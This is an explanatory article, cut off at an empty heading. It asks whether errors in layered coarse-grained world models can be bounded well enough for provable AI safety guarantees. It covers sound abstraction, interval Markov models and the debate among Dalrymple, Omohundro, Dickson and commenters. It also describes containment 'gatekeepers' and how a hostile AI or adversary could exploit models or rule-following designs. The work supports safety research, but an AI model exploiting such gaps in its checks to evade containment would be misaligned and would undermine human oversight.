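# Can errors in layered coarse-grained world models be bounded well enough for safety guarantees?

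## What is a layered world model, and what would a guarantee about it promise?

A world model is a mathematical description of how actions change the world. Engineers use such models to predict how a controller or an aircraft will behave before anyone switches it on. A layered world model describes the same system at several levels of detail. For example, it might describe a gas as colliding molecules at the lowest level, as a fluid with a pressure at the next, and as one component of a chemical plant at the highest. The lower levels stay close to the laws of physics, while the upper levels contain the terms people use to state what they want to avoid, such as a burst tank.

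Some AI safety researchers want to base proofs on models of this kind. Before an AI system took charge of a plant, a proof would show that the chance of harm stays under an agreed limit. The proof would be about the model, so whether its conclusion holds for the plant depends on how far the two can differ, and on whether anyone can reliably bound that difference at every step from physics up to the plant.

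### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general scheme in which a guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification (a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable) and a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification relative to the model. Without a world model, a verifier could check claims about inputs and outputs, for example that a controller never opens a tank's valve more than halfway, but not claims about what happens to the tank.

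In their formal version, the world model is a function *m* that takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. If the set has one member, *m* is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set expresses Knightian uncertainty, meaning that several distributions are possible and the modeller attaches no probabilities to them. The AI system is a policy *π*, a rule that picks actions based on past observations. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (*π*, *m*), the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the guarantee holds if the result lies in a permissible range. The model must also meet the demanding condition of covering every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, and where feasible it should err towards allowing more outcomes than can really occur.

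In practice the number is often an upper limit on the probability of harm. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, gives the example of a limit relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. The evidence that a system meets its specification is a certificate, which a small trusted program can check. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) stress in *Provably Safe Systems* that finding a proof can take an enormous search, while a checker for one standard proof language needs only about 300 lines of code. People therefore don't need to trust the person or program that found the proof, but they still have to trust the model, because the checker never compares it with the world.

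### Six grades of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. (They call the ranks "levels", which has nothing to do with levels of detail; "grades" avoids the clash.)

- Grade 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay buried in the training data and the design of the AI system.
- Grade 1: the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
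- Grade 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, and people test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have written.
- Grade 3: human experts have fully audited the causal models, which a machine may have helped to write.
- Grade 4: a formal proof shows that the models are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Grade 5: there is again no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

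A grade 1 simulator may predict very well, but Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can each lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes going beyond grade 1 with learned models that people can analyze formally and whose abstraction error they can measure.

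Layers become essential at grade 4. A sound abstraction is, roughly, a coarse model that allows everything the detailed system can do, and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that physics is a good basis for such models, because there is good reason to think that the best current theories are completely accurate within certain domains. Quantum gravity, for example, appears to make no difference to present AI systems. The specification should then include a clause that keeps the system inside those domains. Since no one can compute a factory's behavior particle by particle, they propose building approximate models out of one another, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. One safety case may also mix grades, with strong models of the machinery and weaker ones of the people around it.

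Parts of this now exist in machine-checked form. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) describes work in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, and in Physlib, a physics library for Lean. An introductory example there proves that kinetic energy is never negative. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) goes much further. Over about a month, a mathematician directed an AI system that wrote a complete Lean proof of a classical link between two levels, the derivation from many interacting particles of the equation for their average. The computer checks that the proof is correct, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem, as written in Lean, is the one intended.

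### One tank, three levels

For example, suppose a one-cubic-metre steel tank holds nitrogen at about 6 bar, six times atmospheric pressure, and a controller operates its inlet valve and vent. Under the specification, the probability that the pressure reaches 10 bar within one hour must be at most 1 in 100,000.

At the lowest level the tank contains roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ molecules, each with a position and a velocity, so the state is nearly 10²⁷ numbers. At the middle level the state is a pressure, a temperature and an amount of gas. The gas law relates the three, and other equations describe how inflow and heat change them. At the top level the plant is in one of four states, "low", "normal", "high" or "over limit". Once a second the controller reads the state and sets the valves. A table gives the probability of each state one second later.

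Coarse-graining replaces a detailed state with fewer variables that summarise it, and it happens twice here. Each time, a bridging relation specifies which detailed states a coarse state stands for. "Normal" might stand for every pressure from 4 to 8 bar, and "6 bar at 300 kelvin" stands for an enormous number of molecular arrangements. Coarse-graining makes the specification easy to write and the proof easy to find, but it usually reduces accuracy.

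The proof itself takes a few lines. Let *u*ₖ(*s*) be the largest probability, over everything the table allows, that the plant reaches "over limit" within *k* seconds from state *s*. It equals 1 if *s* is already "over limit". For every other state *u*₀(*s*) = 0, and

*u*ₖ₊₁(*s*) = max over allowed distributions *p* of Σ *p*(*s*′) *u*ₖ(*s*′),

where the sum runs over the four states *s*′. The specification holds if *u*₃₆₀₀("normal") is at most 10⁻⁵. Suppose that the table never gives more than 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a jump into "over limit" from any other state. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the total is at most 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the proof is complete.

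The proof establishes that in any four-state system that obeys this table and starts in "normal", this controller lets the system reach "over limit" within 3,600 steps with probability at most 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. Nothing in that result refers to nitrogen, steel, bars or molecules. Two molecular arrangements can have the same average pressure and temperature even though the gas is calm in one and a pressure wave is moving towards a weld in the other. The plant model classes both as "normal" and applies the same row of the table to both. For the result to hold for the molecules, someone must show that "over limit" covers every arrangement in which the pressure on the wall exceeds 10 bar, and that the table allows for everything the arrangements behind each plant state can do in the next second, at probabilities no lower than the real ones. Neither claim follows from the proof about the plant states,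 even if a computer has checked that proof.

### Where a model stops applying

A claim that links one level to another holds only under certain conditions. A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which its stated error holds. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines a similar term, "domain of validation", as the region of inputs for which a model's results compare favourably with the data or theory used as a reference. It separately defines the wider limits within which a model still produces results. A simulation can therefore run normally outside the region where there is reason to trust its results.

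A prediction that rests on several assumptions is reliable only where all of them hold. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) illustrates this with an aluminium rod that strikes an aluminium plate at high speed. The conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy add very little uncertainty. But the analyst also assumes that metal under such pressure flows like a compressible fluid. Assumptions of that sort usually hold over a far smaller range of conditions than the laws do, so they limit where the prediction applies.

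Theorems also have domains, and the tank falls outside the domain of a recent theorem about gases. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) derives the equations of fluid motion from hard spheres that collide according to Newton's laws. Its first step leads from the spheres to the Boltzmann equation, the standard description of a dilute gas, with an error of at most *ε*^*θ*, where *ε* is the diameter of a sphere relative to the box and *θ* is a fixed positive number. One condition is that the collision rate, which is about *Nε*² for *N* spheres, must be much smaller than √(log|log *ε*|). For a molecule 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres across in a one-metre tank, that square root is about 1.8, while the collision rate for nitrogen at 6 bar is about 23 million. The theorem therefore gives no bound for this tank. It also assumes a box without walls (a sphere that leaves on one side re-enters on the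 other), whereas the specification is about the pressure on a wall.

### Four errors that look alike

Suppose that the gas model predicts 7.0 bar and an accurate gauge reads 7.4. The gap can have four quite different origins.

The error may come from coarse-graining. The model uses a single pressure and a single temperature for the whole tank, while the real gas is warmer and more turbulent near the inlet. This error would remain even with perfect data, exact arithmetic and complete laws, because the discarded detail affects what happens next. The error may instead be numerical, because the computer advances the equations in finite time steps and rounds its results, and the program may contain bugs. Shorter steps and better code reduce numerical error.

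Or the model's equations may be fine but its inputs wrong. Perhaps the valve passes 5 per cent more gas than its data sheet lists, or the tank started at 310 kelvin instead of 300. Only measurement helps with such errors. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not solve this problem. They give the example of toxicity, because whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

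The last possibility is that the model leaves out some of the physics. For example, an impurity in the nitrogen may react with the tank wall and release heat, but the model contains no chemistry. Moving to a more detailed level does not help if the molecular description also leaves out the reaction.

Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, divide sources of uncertainty into model inputs, numerical approximation and model form. Coarse-graining error and missing physics both fall under model form. For a layered model it is useful to separate them, because a proof that starts from the lower level can bound the error from coarse-graining but not the effect of something the lower level omits. Roy and Oberkampf note that some gaps in model form, such as those in assumptions about damage, misuse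 or a hostile environment, are hard even to identify.

A comparison with measurements shows only the combined effect of all four sources of error. Calibration, the adjustment of parameters until a model agrees with a reference, can therefore improve the agreement without correcting the cause of the error. An engineer could raise the valve coefficient until the model gives 7.4 bar. If the real cause was the reaction at the wall, the model would match at this setting but could be wrong again at another. The National Research Council found that common practice concentrates on uncertain inputs and gives the other sources substantially less attention.

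### True, and tight enough to decide

A bound on any of these errors must be true, meaning that the real error never exceeds it anywhere in the domain where people rely on it. It must also be tight enough to settle the decision at hand.

Whether a guarantee is true always depends on its assumptions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier AI systems. In the tank example, the assumptions include the two bridging relations and every number in the table. An average error measured over a hundred test runs, however small, does not pass the first test by itself.

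How tight an error bound must be depends on the safety margin. If the limit is 10 bar, an error bound of half a bar is tight enough for a controller that never lets the modelled pressure rise above 8 bar, but too loose for one that runs the tank at 9.8 bar. The loosest bounds are vacuous. For example, "the probability of harm is at most 1" is true of every system, so it can't help anyone decide about a particular one.

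The second test is severe when the guarantee concerns rare events. Dalrymple and colleagues give a rule: if a model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, then a specification that certainly holds in the model for *n* steps holds in the world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If a plant model is wrong with probability at most one in a million each second, the rule allows a failure probability of about 0.0036 over 3,600 seconds, some 360 times the limit for the tank. The proof about the plant states already allows a failure probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ out of the permitted 10⁻⁵. If the remainder has to cover the model's errors, *ε* can be no larger than about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or roughly one wrong second in forty years.

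## Who wants proofs that reach down to physics, and who doubts them?

Some researchers believe that people can build models reliable enough for a guarantee like the tank's, even for much larger systems, by connecting every level to physics. Others think the connections are too loose to support a proof. They have argued mostly in essays and comments on internet forums, while a British government agency has funded research on the mathematics and software needed to build such models.

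### From quantum chemistry upward

David Dalrymple, who designed the Safeguarded AI programme and was its first director, set out the idea in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). People would specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, without having to write human values down in mathematics. Dalrymple concedes that even this is hard, mostly because human concepts have to be connected to the physical mechanisms through which an AI system can act. AI systems of roughly human ability would therefore do much of the work of formalising scientific models, "from quantum chemistry to atmospheric dynamics", and the relations that link one level to another. People could then write "clean water" in a specification and trace the term down to molecules.

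He gives two reasons for basing everything on physics. Powerful AI systems may change the world so much that patterns learned from past data stop holding, but the underlying physical phenomena will probably stay the same. Scientific explanations are also compact enough for people to understand. A very capable system's plan might be too complex for any human team to review, but a team could still review the model and the specification, then have a program check that the plan satisfies them. He thinks tests can't replace the proof because they cover only some possible situations. He accepts that nobody can prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, so the proofs would limit the probability of such a catastrophe.

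*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, written by Kolly and Segerie and proofread by Dalrymple, explains the scheme in more detail. Language models would write the world model, and people would check it line by line. It would be a collection of models, since many sciences have competing theories. It would include fine detail only where that detail matters. For example, if a robot is doing a chemistry experiment in a room, the model needs the laws of chemistry to rule out an explosion, but without the experiment it can usually leave out the microscopic level. The model would not need anything below quantum chemistry, because a verified AI system would be too cautious to attempt risky physics experiments.

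The plan depends on several hypotheses, and two of them concern the model. The first is that scientists can assemble a set of models large enough that reality is always close to at least one of them, yet still practical to compute with. Dalrymple expected this to be one of the largest scientific projects in history, though less costly than the Large Hadron Collider. The second is that a verifier can prove useful limits on what an AI system does inside such a model. Kolly and Segerie point to fast progress in verification: the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But tools for verifying agents that act in an environment still worked only in simple settings. Kolly and Segerie also did not know how much of the biosphere and human civilisation the model would have to include.

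Physics helps least with modelling people. Dalrymple wants the model to leave human decisions mostly open, as Knightian uncertainty, instead of predicting them. One commenter asked how this could work, since any useful action by an AI system will have side effects on people, and the specification has to permit those while forbidding propaganda. Another suggested that short time limits on each plan would help, but admitted that this did not directly answer the question. Leaving human behaviour open also makes bounds looser, because the proof must hold for everything people might do.

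### The objection about missed states

A different reader of Dalrymple's list doubted that the checking step was feasible even in principle. Existing tools such as COOL-MC, which verifies trained agents, query the agent's neural network to build a finite table of states and transition probabilities, much like the table for the tank, and then check that table. A model of the real world has far too many states for this. The verifier must either stop when it runs out of time and computing power, leaving some states unchecked, or group states together, which makes the answer depend on how good the grouping is. In the tank, either option could miss the pressure wave heading for a weld.

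Dalrymple agreed with most of this. Verifying a real system does require someone to reduce an infinite space of states to a finite one, machine learning would probably produce most of these reductions, and tighter bounds take more computing time. The disagreement was about whether the result can be trusted. Dalrymple replied that a verifier can reach a bound in finite time that is sound for the infinite model, for example by using a table whose entries are ranges wide enough to cover every state in a group. If the grouping is poor, the ranges come out wide and the bound is too loose to justify confidence in the AI system. The system then never leaves its box, and the failure is "a flop rather than a foom". ("Foom" is slang for an AI system that quickly grows beyond anyone's control.)

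This answers the commenter's objection as stated, because a sound bound covers every state and gives up only precision. But Dalrymple claimed soundness only with respect to a model. If the fluid equations leave out the reaction at the tank wall, a verifier could still derive a tight bound and approve a controller that bursts the tank, which is a more dangerous failure than a flop.

Dalrymple also did not expect existing checking methods to scale well, and thought AI systems would have to search for proofs that combine many kinds of argument, a single coarse-graining being just one of them. Before that, someone would have to invent a mathematical language in which models at different levels fit together. Dalrymple considered this the hard part and wanted people to work on it first.

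### Proof as a defence against an adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs of safety mainly because they think a hostile AI system would very likely find and exploit the weakness in any system without one. No AI can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is, so they would build machines that will not run without a proof. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. With these safeguards, the design program would reject any molecule not provably safe for humans, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would run without a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories first, then the chips that run advanced AI.

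The plan relies on the strong claim that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". This is plausible for digital systems. The plan's proponents point out that it is easy to write a formal specification under which nobody gains access to a computer without valid credentials. Specifying that a new molecule is "safe for humans" is much harder because it requires a model of the human body, and a proof of safety would be only as reliable as that model.

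In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) mainly criticises claims of the second kind. Dickson's first example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the landing computer's design was free of bugs for all permitted inputs, but their proof didn't cover the descent itself or the possibility of a transistor failing. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software, so even perfect software verification would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

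Biology is even harder to simulate. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a cell of two billion atoms, and they chose an artificially minimal cell to make this feasible. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its harm. Simulating a body would also require data on its starting state. A map of one cubic millimetre of brain, a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry.

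Dickson adds that even a perfect proof about a DNA synthesiser applies only to its design. The buyer also has to know that the actual machine matches that design, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults, so a guarantee about a physical device would require intensive and continuing inspection.

One commenter objected that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Proving that a synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The objection is fair. Dickson's examples make a strong case that nobody will soon prove a new molecule harmless, but a much weaker one against proving that a system meets a narrow specification. However, a list of known pathogens gives no protection from an unknown one.

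Dickson's forecast about AI has held up less well. He expected major help from AI to come only with superintelligence, if at all. Omohundro replied that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. It has reached that level, as the month-long Lean proof of the Vlasov equation illustrates. But Dickson thought the greatest difficulties came before the proofs, in building the models and measuring the starting conditions, and faster proofs do little to help with the measurements.

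### Could anyone predict ice?

Omohundro's reply also began a long argument about physics. Dickson had written that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Omohundro answered that physics does have a complete set for everyday purposes. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover all ordinary human experience, at energies below about 10¹¹ electron volts (chemical bonds involve less than 10 electron volts). Omohundro added that physicists have precise higher-level models of fluids, elastic solids and plasmas, and that each branch of engineering has its own models and design rules, which experiments and formal arguments ground in fundamental physics.

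A second commenter offered to bet against the claim about everyday experience. The commenter argued that nobody can compute an everyday phenomenon from quantum field theory, the framework of the Standard Model, because the calculation is far too large, so nobody would know if the theory conflicted with what engineers observe in turbulence or manufacturing. The commenter added that people often notice the errors of an old theory only once they have a better one. Newton's theory of gravity predicted motion in the solar system with small errors that looked like noise until relativity revealed a pattern in them.

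A third commenter sided with Omohundro, arguing that physicists know how quantum field theory reduces to quantum chemistry, and how that reduces to fluid dynamics and solid mechanics, with known accuracy in given situations, even though nobody simulates a transistor from the Standard Model. Each simplification loses fidelity, but "in a legible way". The physicist knows what the approximation leaves out and why that is acceptable, and can check it with a more accurate calculation. For example, no one has included the gravity between molecules when calculating the freezing point of water, because everyone knows it is negligible.

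The sceptic disagreed that the levels connect so neatly. The approximations are local, and a physicist makes different assumptions for optical fibres, friction, fluids and semiconductors. There is no general method for getting from a lower level to a higher one. Engineers often overbuild to suppress effects that they have no good abstraction for, and they usually get smaller errors by fitting a model to data at the higher level than by deriving it from below. The sceptic then proposed a test. A highly educated person who has all of quantum field theory but no experience of water freezing is asked how water freezes under pressure. They would have no idea that it forms high-pressure structures such as ice VII. The sceptic wrote that this gap would be "the death of anything like formal verification".

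Here the third commenter gave up some ground, saying that they probably agreed about formal verification and were defending a narrower claim. If an impossibly powerful computer simulated water from the Standard Model with no approximations, it would find the freezing point that people measure. The commenter supported this one level at a time:

- The weak nuclear force and gravity make no relevant difference to freezing.
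- For the strong force, supercomputers can calculate the mass of a proton quite well, but direct calculations reach only about two nuclear particles and oxygen has 16. Physicists therefore switch to an approximate theory of the nucleus.
- Nuclei, electrons and light then remain, and the theory of these is extremely accurate. Two very different ways of measuring its central constant agree to one part in 10⁸.
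- For helium, with two electrons, theory and measurement agree to within parts per million, apart from a discrepancy 1.7 times the stated uncertainty.

For larger systems, the commenter relied on simulations that start from known physics and have no adjustable parameters. But researchers might still keep changing their approximations until the answer looks right. As evidence that researchers in the field are honest, the commenter mentioned density functional theory, for decades the main computationally practical way to calculate a semiconductor's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can conduct. The method consistently underestimates the gap. Researchers all knew this and did not accept special corrections that would have hidden the error.

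That example shows honesty, but also the problem for guarantees. Researchers learned the size of the band-gap error by measuring real semiconductors. No theorem bounded it in advance, so for an unmeasured material they can expect a similar error but can't rule out a larger one.

Omohundro and the third commenter make a good case for the lowest level. Its theory has passed very precise tests, and missing fundamental physics is unlikely to be what makes a chemical plant's model fail. Their case for the links between levels is weaker. A physicist can often identify the term an approximation drops and give a good reason to think it is small, but a certificate requires a numerical bound on the error that holds across the whole domain. The commenter's account of the levels from the oxygen nucleus up to ice includes no such bound.

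The sceptic is right that people usually discover these links by looking at the higher level first. But a proof does not have to start from ignorance. Someone who has seen ice VII can write down a coarse model of it and then try to prove that the finer model implies it, and this may succeed even if nobody could have predicted the ice. The difficulty arises when the coarse model gets its numbers from measurements and no proof connects them to the level below. A guarantee can still use that model, but it then rests on the measurements at that point and no longer on fundamental physics. (Another commenter noted that Carroll's claim is itself modest and is compatible with a need for many further approximations.)

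### Bridges, databases and cosmic rays

Dickson had also written that guarantees about the physical world would at best cover rough approximations over short periods. Omohundro replied that the world has about five million bridges, that many have stood for centuries, and that engineers design new ones from rules whose range of validity they know. He said an AI system could produce a design together with a Lean proof that the design follows those rules.

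The sceptic from the argument about water replied that the rules work because their users want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted a collapse could search for a design that obeys every rule and still falls down. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and said that designers would need to consider every action the adversary could take and prove each region of possibilities safe. So the record of real bridges is good evidence that coarse models can be reliable in ordinary use, but poor evidence about designs that a hostile system has chosen.

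A programmer in the same thread doubted that anyone could write the specification. It is feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a description of every way its harmless-looking messages could damage the rest of the internet. That environment is entirely software, which people can in principle know exactly, and the programmer expected biology to be far harder. The objection applies to the condition that a world model must cover every relevant effect of the AI system. Omohundro replied that people should concentrate on infrastructure designed from the start to be verifiable.

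The participants also disagreed about where the physics stops being valid. The sceptic pointed out that cosmic rays can exceed 10¹¹ electron volts. Omohundro replied that most have far less energy, that an adversary would find the extreme ones very hard to produce, and that infrastructure should ideally detect attempts to push it outside the domain of its models. (Someone raised chaos too, and he answered that people can prove some long-term properties, such as conservation of energy, without simulating anything.)

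### Safeguarded AI, from gatekeeper to firewall

Dalrymple was able to try the idea at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. The first thesis for the programme there, published in February 2024 and later revised, describes a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only after a checker had accepted a proof about the system's behaviour in a world model. ARIA would fund the mathematics and software for such models; machine learning to produce models, proofs and verifiable controllers; and applications in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials.

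An appendix lists open research questions that Dalrymple's team drafted before a workshop in December 2023. One is whether anyone can build a proof system that bounds the probabilities of events in systems that mix continuous change with sudden switches, and that lets proofs use "abstractions and approximations that have certified error bounds". A follow-up question is whether this would extend to the numerical methods that computers use to solve the equations of physics. How to bound errors between levels was therefore still an open question when the programme began.

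The thesis also describes the applications Dalrymple thought suitable. Scientists should already understand the phenomenon well and be able to measure it in enough detail, and small differences in starting conditions should not make the predictions unreliable. Ideally, the only difficulty would be the number of moving parts. These criteria exclude much of what Dickson considered hopeless, including the effect of an unknown virus on a body. In case the model fails anyway, the thesis proposes monitors that compare incoming data with the model while the system runs, and a backup controller that takes over when verification of the main one fails.

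In the revised version, Dalrymple relaxed the standard of evidence. Besides sound bounds, the programme would now consider estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees", provided they incorporated adversarial training. Such estimates approach the right answer as computation grows without limit, but after any finite amount of computation they may still be too low. Dalrymple's 2023 defence, that a bad coarse-graining leads only to a loose bound, does not apply to these estimates.

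Loose bounds also have a drawback. Dalrymple argued that rival developers might agree to limit advanced AI to systems with quantitative guarantees, but only if the research took less than about 15 years and the guaranteed systems delivered more than about 5 per cent of the economic value of unconstrained AI. If the bounds were so loose that nearly every useful system remained in containment, the agreement would lose its appeal, and developers could deploy systems with no guarantee.

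The programme changed course in late 2025. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the main machine-learning award shortly before applications closed. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the award was meant to develop would soon arrive without it. ARIA would instead broaden the mathematical toolkit beyond the control of physical systems to include software, hardware and less formal kinds of knowledge. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet, to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He favoured it partly because results come back much faster in information technology.

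Ammann, now the programme's director, confirmed the new direction in May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to the toolkit. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first application. It still has a very broad theoretical aim, which is to develop a common language for models with discrete or continuous states and with both probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty. By May 2026 the toolkit was fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still unallocated. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

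Choosing cybersecurity avoids most of the dispute about water, because the lower level of a firewall is program code. People wrote it and a computer can read it exactly, so nobody has to derive it from nature. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. But for scientific models of the climate, epidemics or the economy, she suggests that the target of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", because the evidence is varied and the causes are uncertain. In the usual sense of the word, a model is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another. That is worth checking, particularly when many teams contribute parts, but a consistent epidemic model can still predict half the real number of deaths. A safety guarantee that relied on such a model would need a separate argument that its predictions are close enough to the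 truth.

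## How can a coarse model support a valid proof if it is inaccurate?

A coarse model can be inaccurate and still support a valid proof if it is a sound abstraction, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do. Suppose a model of a tank predicts only that the pressure one second from now will be between 5 and 9 bar. This is a poor forecast, but if the real pressure always falls in that range, it is enough to prove that the pressure will be below 10 bar at that moment. A more precise model that predicts 6.2 bar and is usually right can't prove this, because it doesn't rule out the pressure occasionally reaching 10 bar.

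Computer scientists call a model an over-approximation if it allows everything the real system can do and more. If it allows far too much, a verifier rejects even a safe controller, which is the failure Dalrymple described.

### Why safety in the coarse model carries over

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal definition of a sound abstraction, which has three ingredients:

- *f*: *X* → Δ*X* is the detailed dynamics. For each detailed state in *X* it gives a probability distribution over the next one.
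- *a*: *X* → 𝒫*A* is the bridging relation. For each detailed state it gives the set of coarse states in *A* that may stand for it.
- *g*: *A* → Δ*A* is the coarse dynamics.

The abstraction is sound if

*f* ∘ *a* ⪯ *a* ∘ *g*,

where both sides read from left to right. On the left, the detailed system takes a step and the bridging relation then summarises the result. On the right, the bridging relation summarises the starting state and the coarse model then takes a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows everything the left-hand side can produce.

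*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) states the condition in a form that is easier to check. Each detailed state lies in exactly one coarse state, and each coarse state has a set of allowed distributions over the next coarse state. The model is sound if, for every detailed state, the true distribution over the next coarse state belongs to the set allowed for its current coarse state. The coarse state that represents harm must also contain every detailed state that counts as harm.

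The transfer of safety then takes a few lines to prove. Let *v*ₖ(*x*) be the true probability that the system comes to harm within *k* steps from *x*. Let *u*ₖ(*s*) be the worst-case probability in the coarse model, which the tank proof computed from its table. The claim is that *v*ₖ(*x*) ≤ *u*ₖ(*s*) whenever *x* lies in *s*. For *k* = 0 this is true because every harmful *x* lies in the harmful coarse state, where *u*₀ = 1. If *s* itself is harmful, *u* stays at 1 and the claim is trivial. Otherwise, suppose that the claim holds for *k* steps. Then

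*v*ₖ₊₁(*x*) = average of *v*ₖ(*x*′) ≤ Σ *p*ₓ(*s*′) *u*ₖ(*s*′) ≤ *u*ₖ₊₁(*s*).

The first inequality replaces the risk at each possible next state *x*′ with the bound for its coarse state. The second holds because *p*ₓ is one of the allowed distributions, and *u*ₖ₊₁ is the maximum over all of them. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a much wider class of specifications, including those about what happens infinitely often.

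This argument works even if the coarse model is inaccurate. It can also be repeated from level to level. If the plant table is sound for the gas model, and the gas model is sound for the molecules, then the plant table is sound for the molecules. Sound abstraction is therefore attractive for a layered world model, because nobody has to add up errors along the chain, as they would with models that may err in either direction.

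### A table of ranges

The standard form of Dalrymple's table of probability ranges is the interval Markov decision process. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) describes the standard method. An engineer divides the space of detailed states into cells. For each cell *s*, each action and each target cell *t*, a program finds the smallest and largest probability of moving into *t* from any point in *s*. The program then computes the worst case as in the tank proof, except that the controller picks its best action at each step.

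A toy tank with three cells shows how this works. Its pressure is far more erratic than a real tank's, which keeps the numbers readable. If the pressure is now *x* bar, after one step it will be

*x*′ = 3 + *x*/2 + *w*,

where *w* is equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and 3. So the next pressure is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 + *x*/2 and 6 + *x*/2. The tank starts at 5 bar, and the question is how likely it is to reach 10 bar within three steps.

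The cells are "normal" (2 to 8 bar), "high" (8 to 10) and "over limit" (10 or more). From 4 bar or less, the tank can't reach "high" in one step. From just under 8 bar, the next pressure lies between 5 and 10, so it lands in "high" with probability 2/5. The range for this transition is therefore 0 to 0.4. The same reasoning gives the other entries:

| From | To normal | To high | To over limit |
|---|---|---|---|
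| Normal | 0.6 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 |
| High | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 |

The controller is already built into the equation, so there are no actions left to choose. As the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes, the model then reduces to an interval Markov chain. The worst case is easy to work out:

- Within one step, the risk is at most 0.2 from "high" and 0 from "normal".
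- Within two steps, it is at most 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 from "normal", and 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.28 from "high".
- Within three steps, it is at most 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.16 from "normal".

The three-cell model therefore proves that the risk is at most 16 per cent. An exact calculation from 5 bar gives 1.7 per cent, so the bound is true but about nine times the exact risk.

Most of the excess comes from combining worst cases that rarely occur together. The calculation uses a probability of 0.4 for a jump from "normal" to "high", which is right only just under 8 bar, and 0.2 for a jump from "high" to "over limit", which is right only just under 10. But a tank that was just under 8 bar is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 10 one step later, so it is rarely just under 10. From any normal pressure, the true risk within two steps is at most 0.04, half of what the table gives. The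 same mismatch occurs at each further step, and over a long period the bound can climb towards 1 and guarantee nothing useful while the real risk is still small.

### Learned controllers

A neural network makes the table harder to build, because it may choose different actions at two points in the same cell. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) therefore split each cell until bounds on the network's output show that it picks the same action throughout each piece. They trained one network to keep a pendulum upright and another to balance a pole on a moving cart, and added a fault that makes each action run twice with probability 0.2. They then computed, for each region of starting states, an upper bound on the probability of failure within seven time steps.

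For part of the pendulum's starting region the bound was zero, so the controller is certain not to fail within seven steps from there. That is a short period compared with the training episodes, which ran for up to 1,000 steps. The first table had up to about 160,000 states, and the whole analysis took roughly 50 minutes on a desktop computer.

### What smaller cells cost

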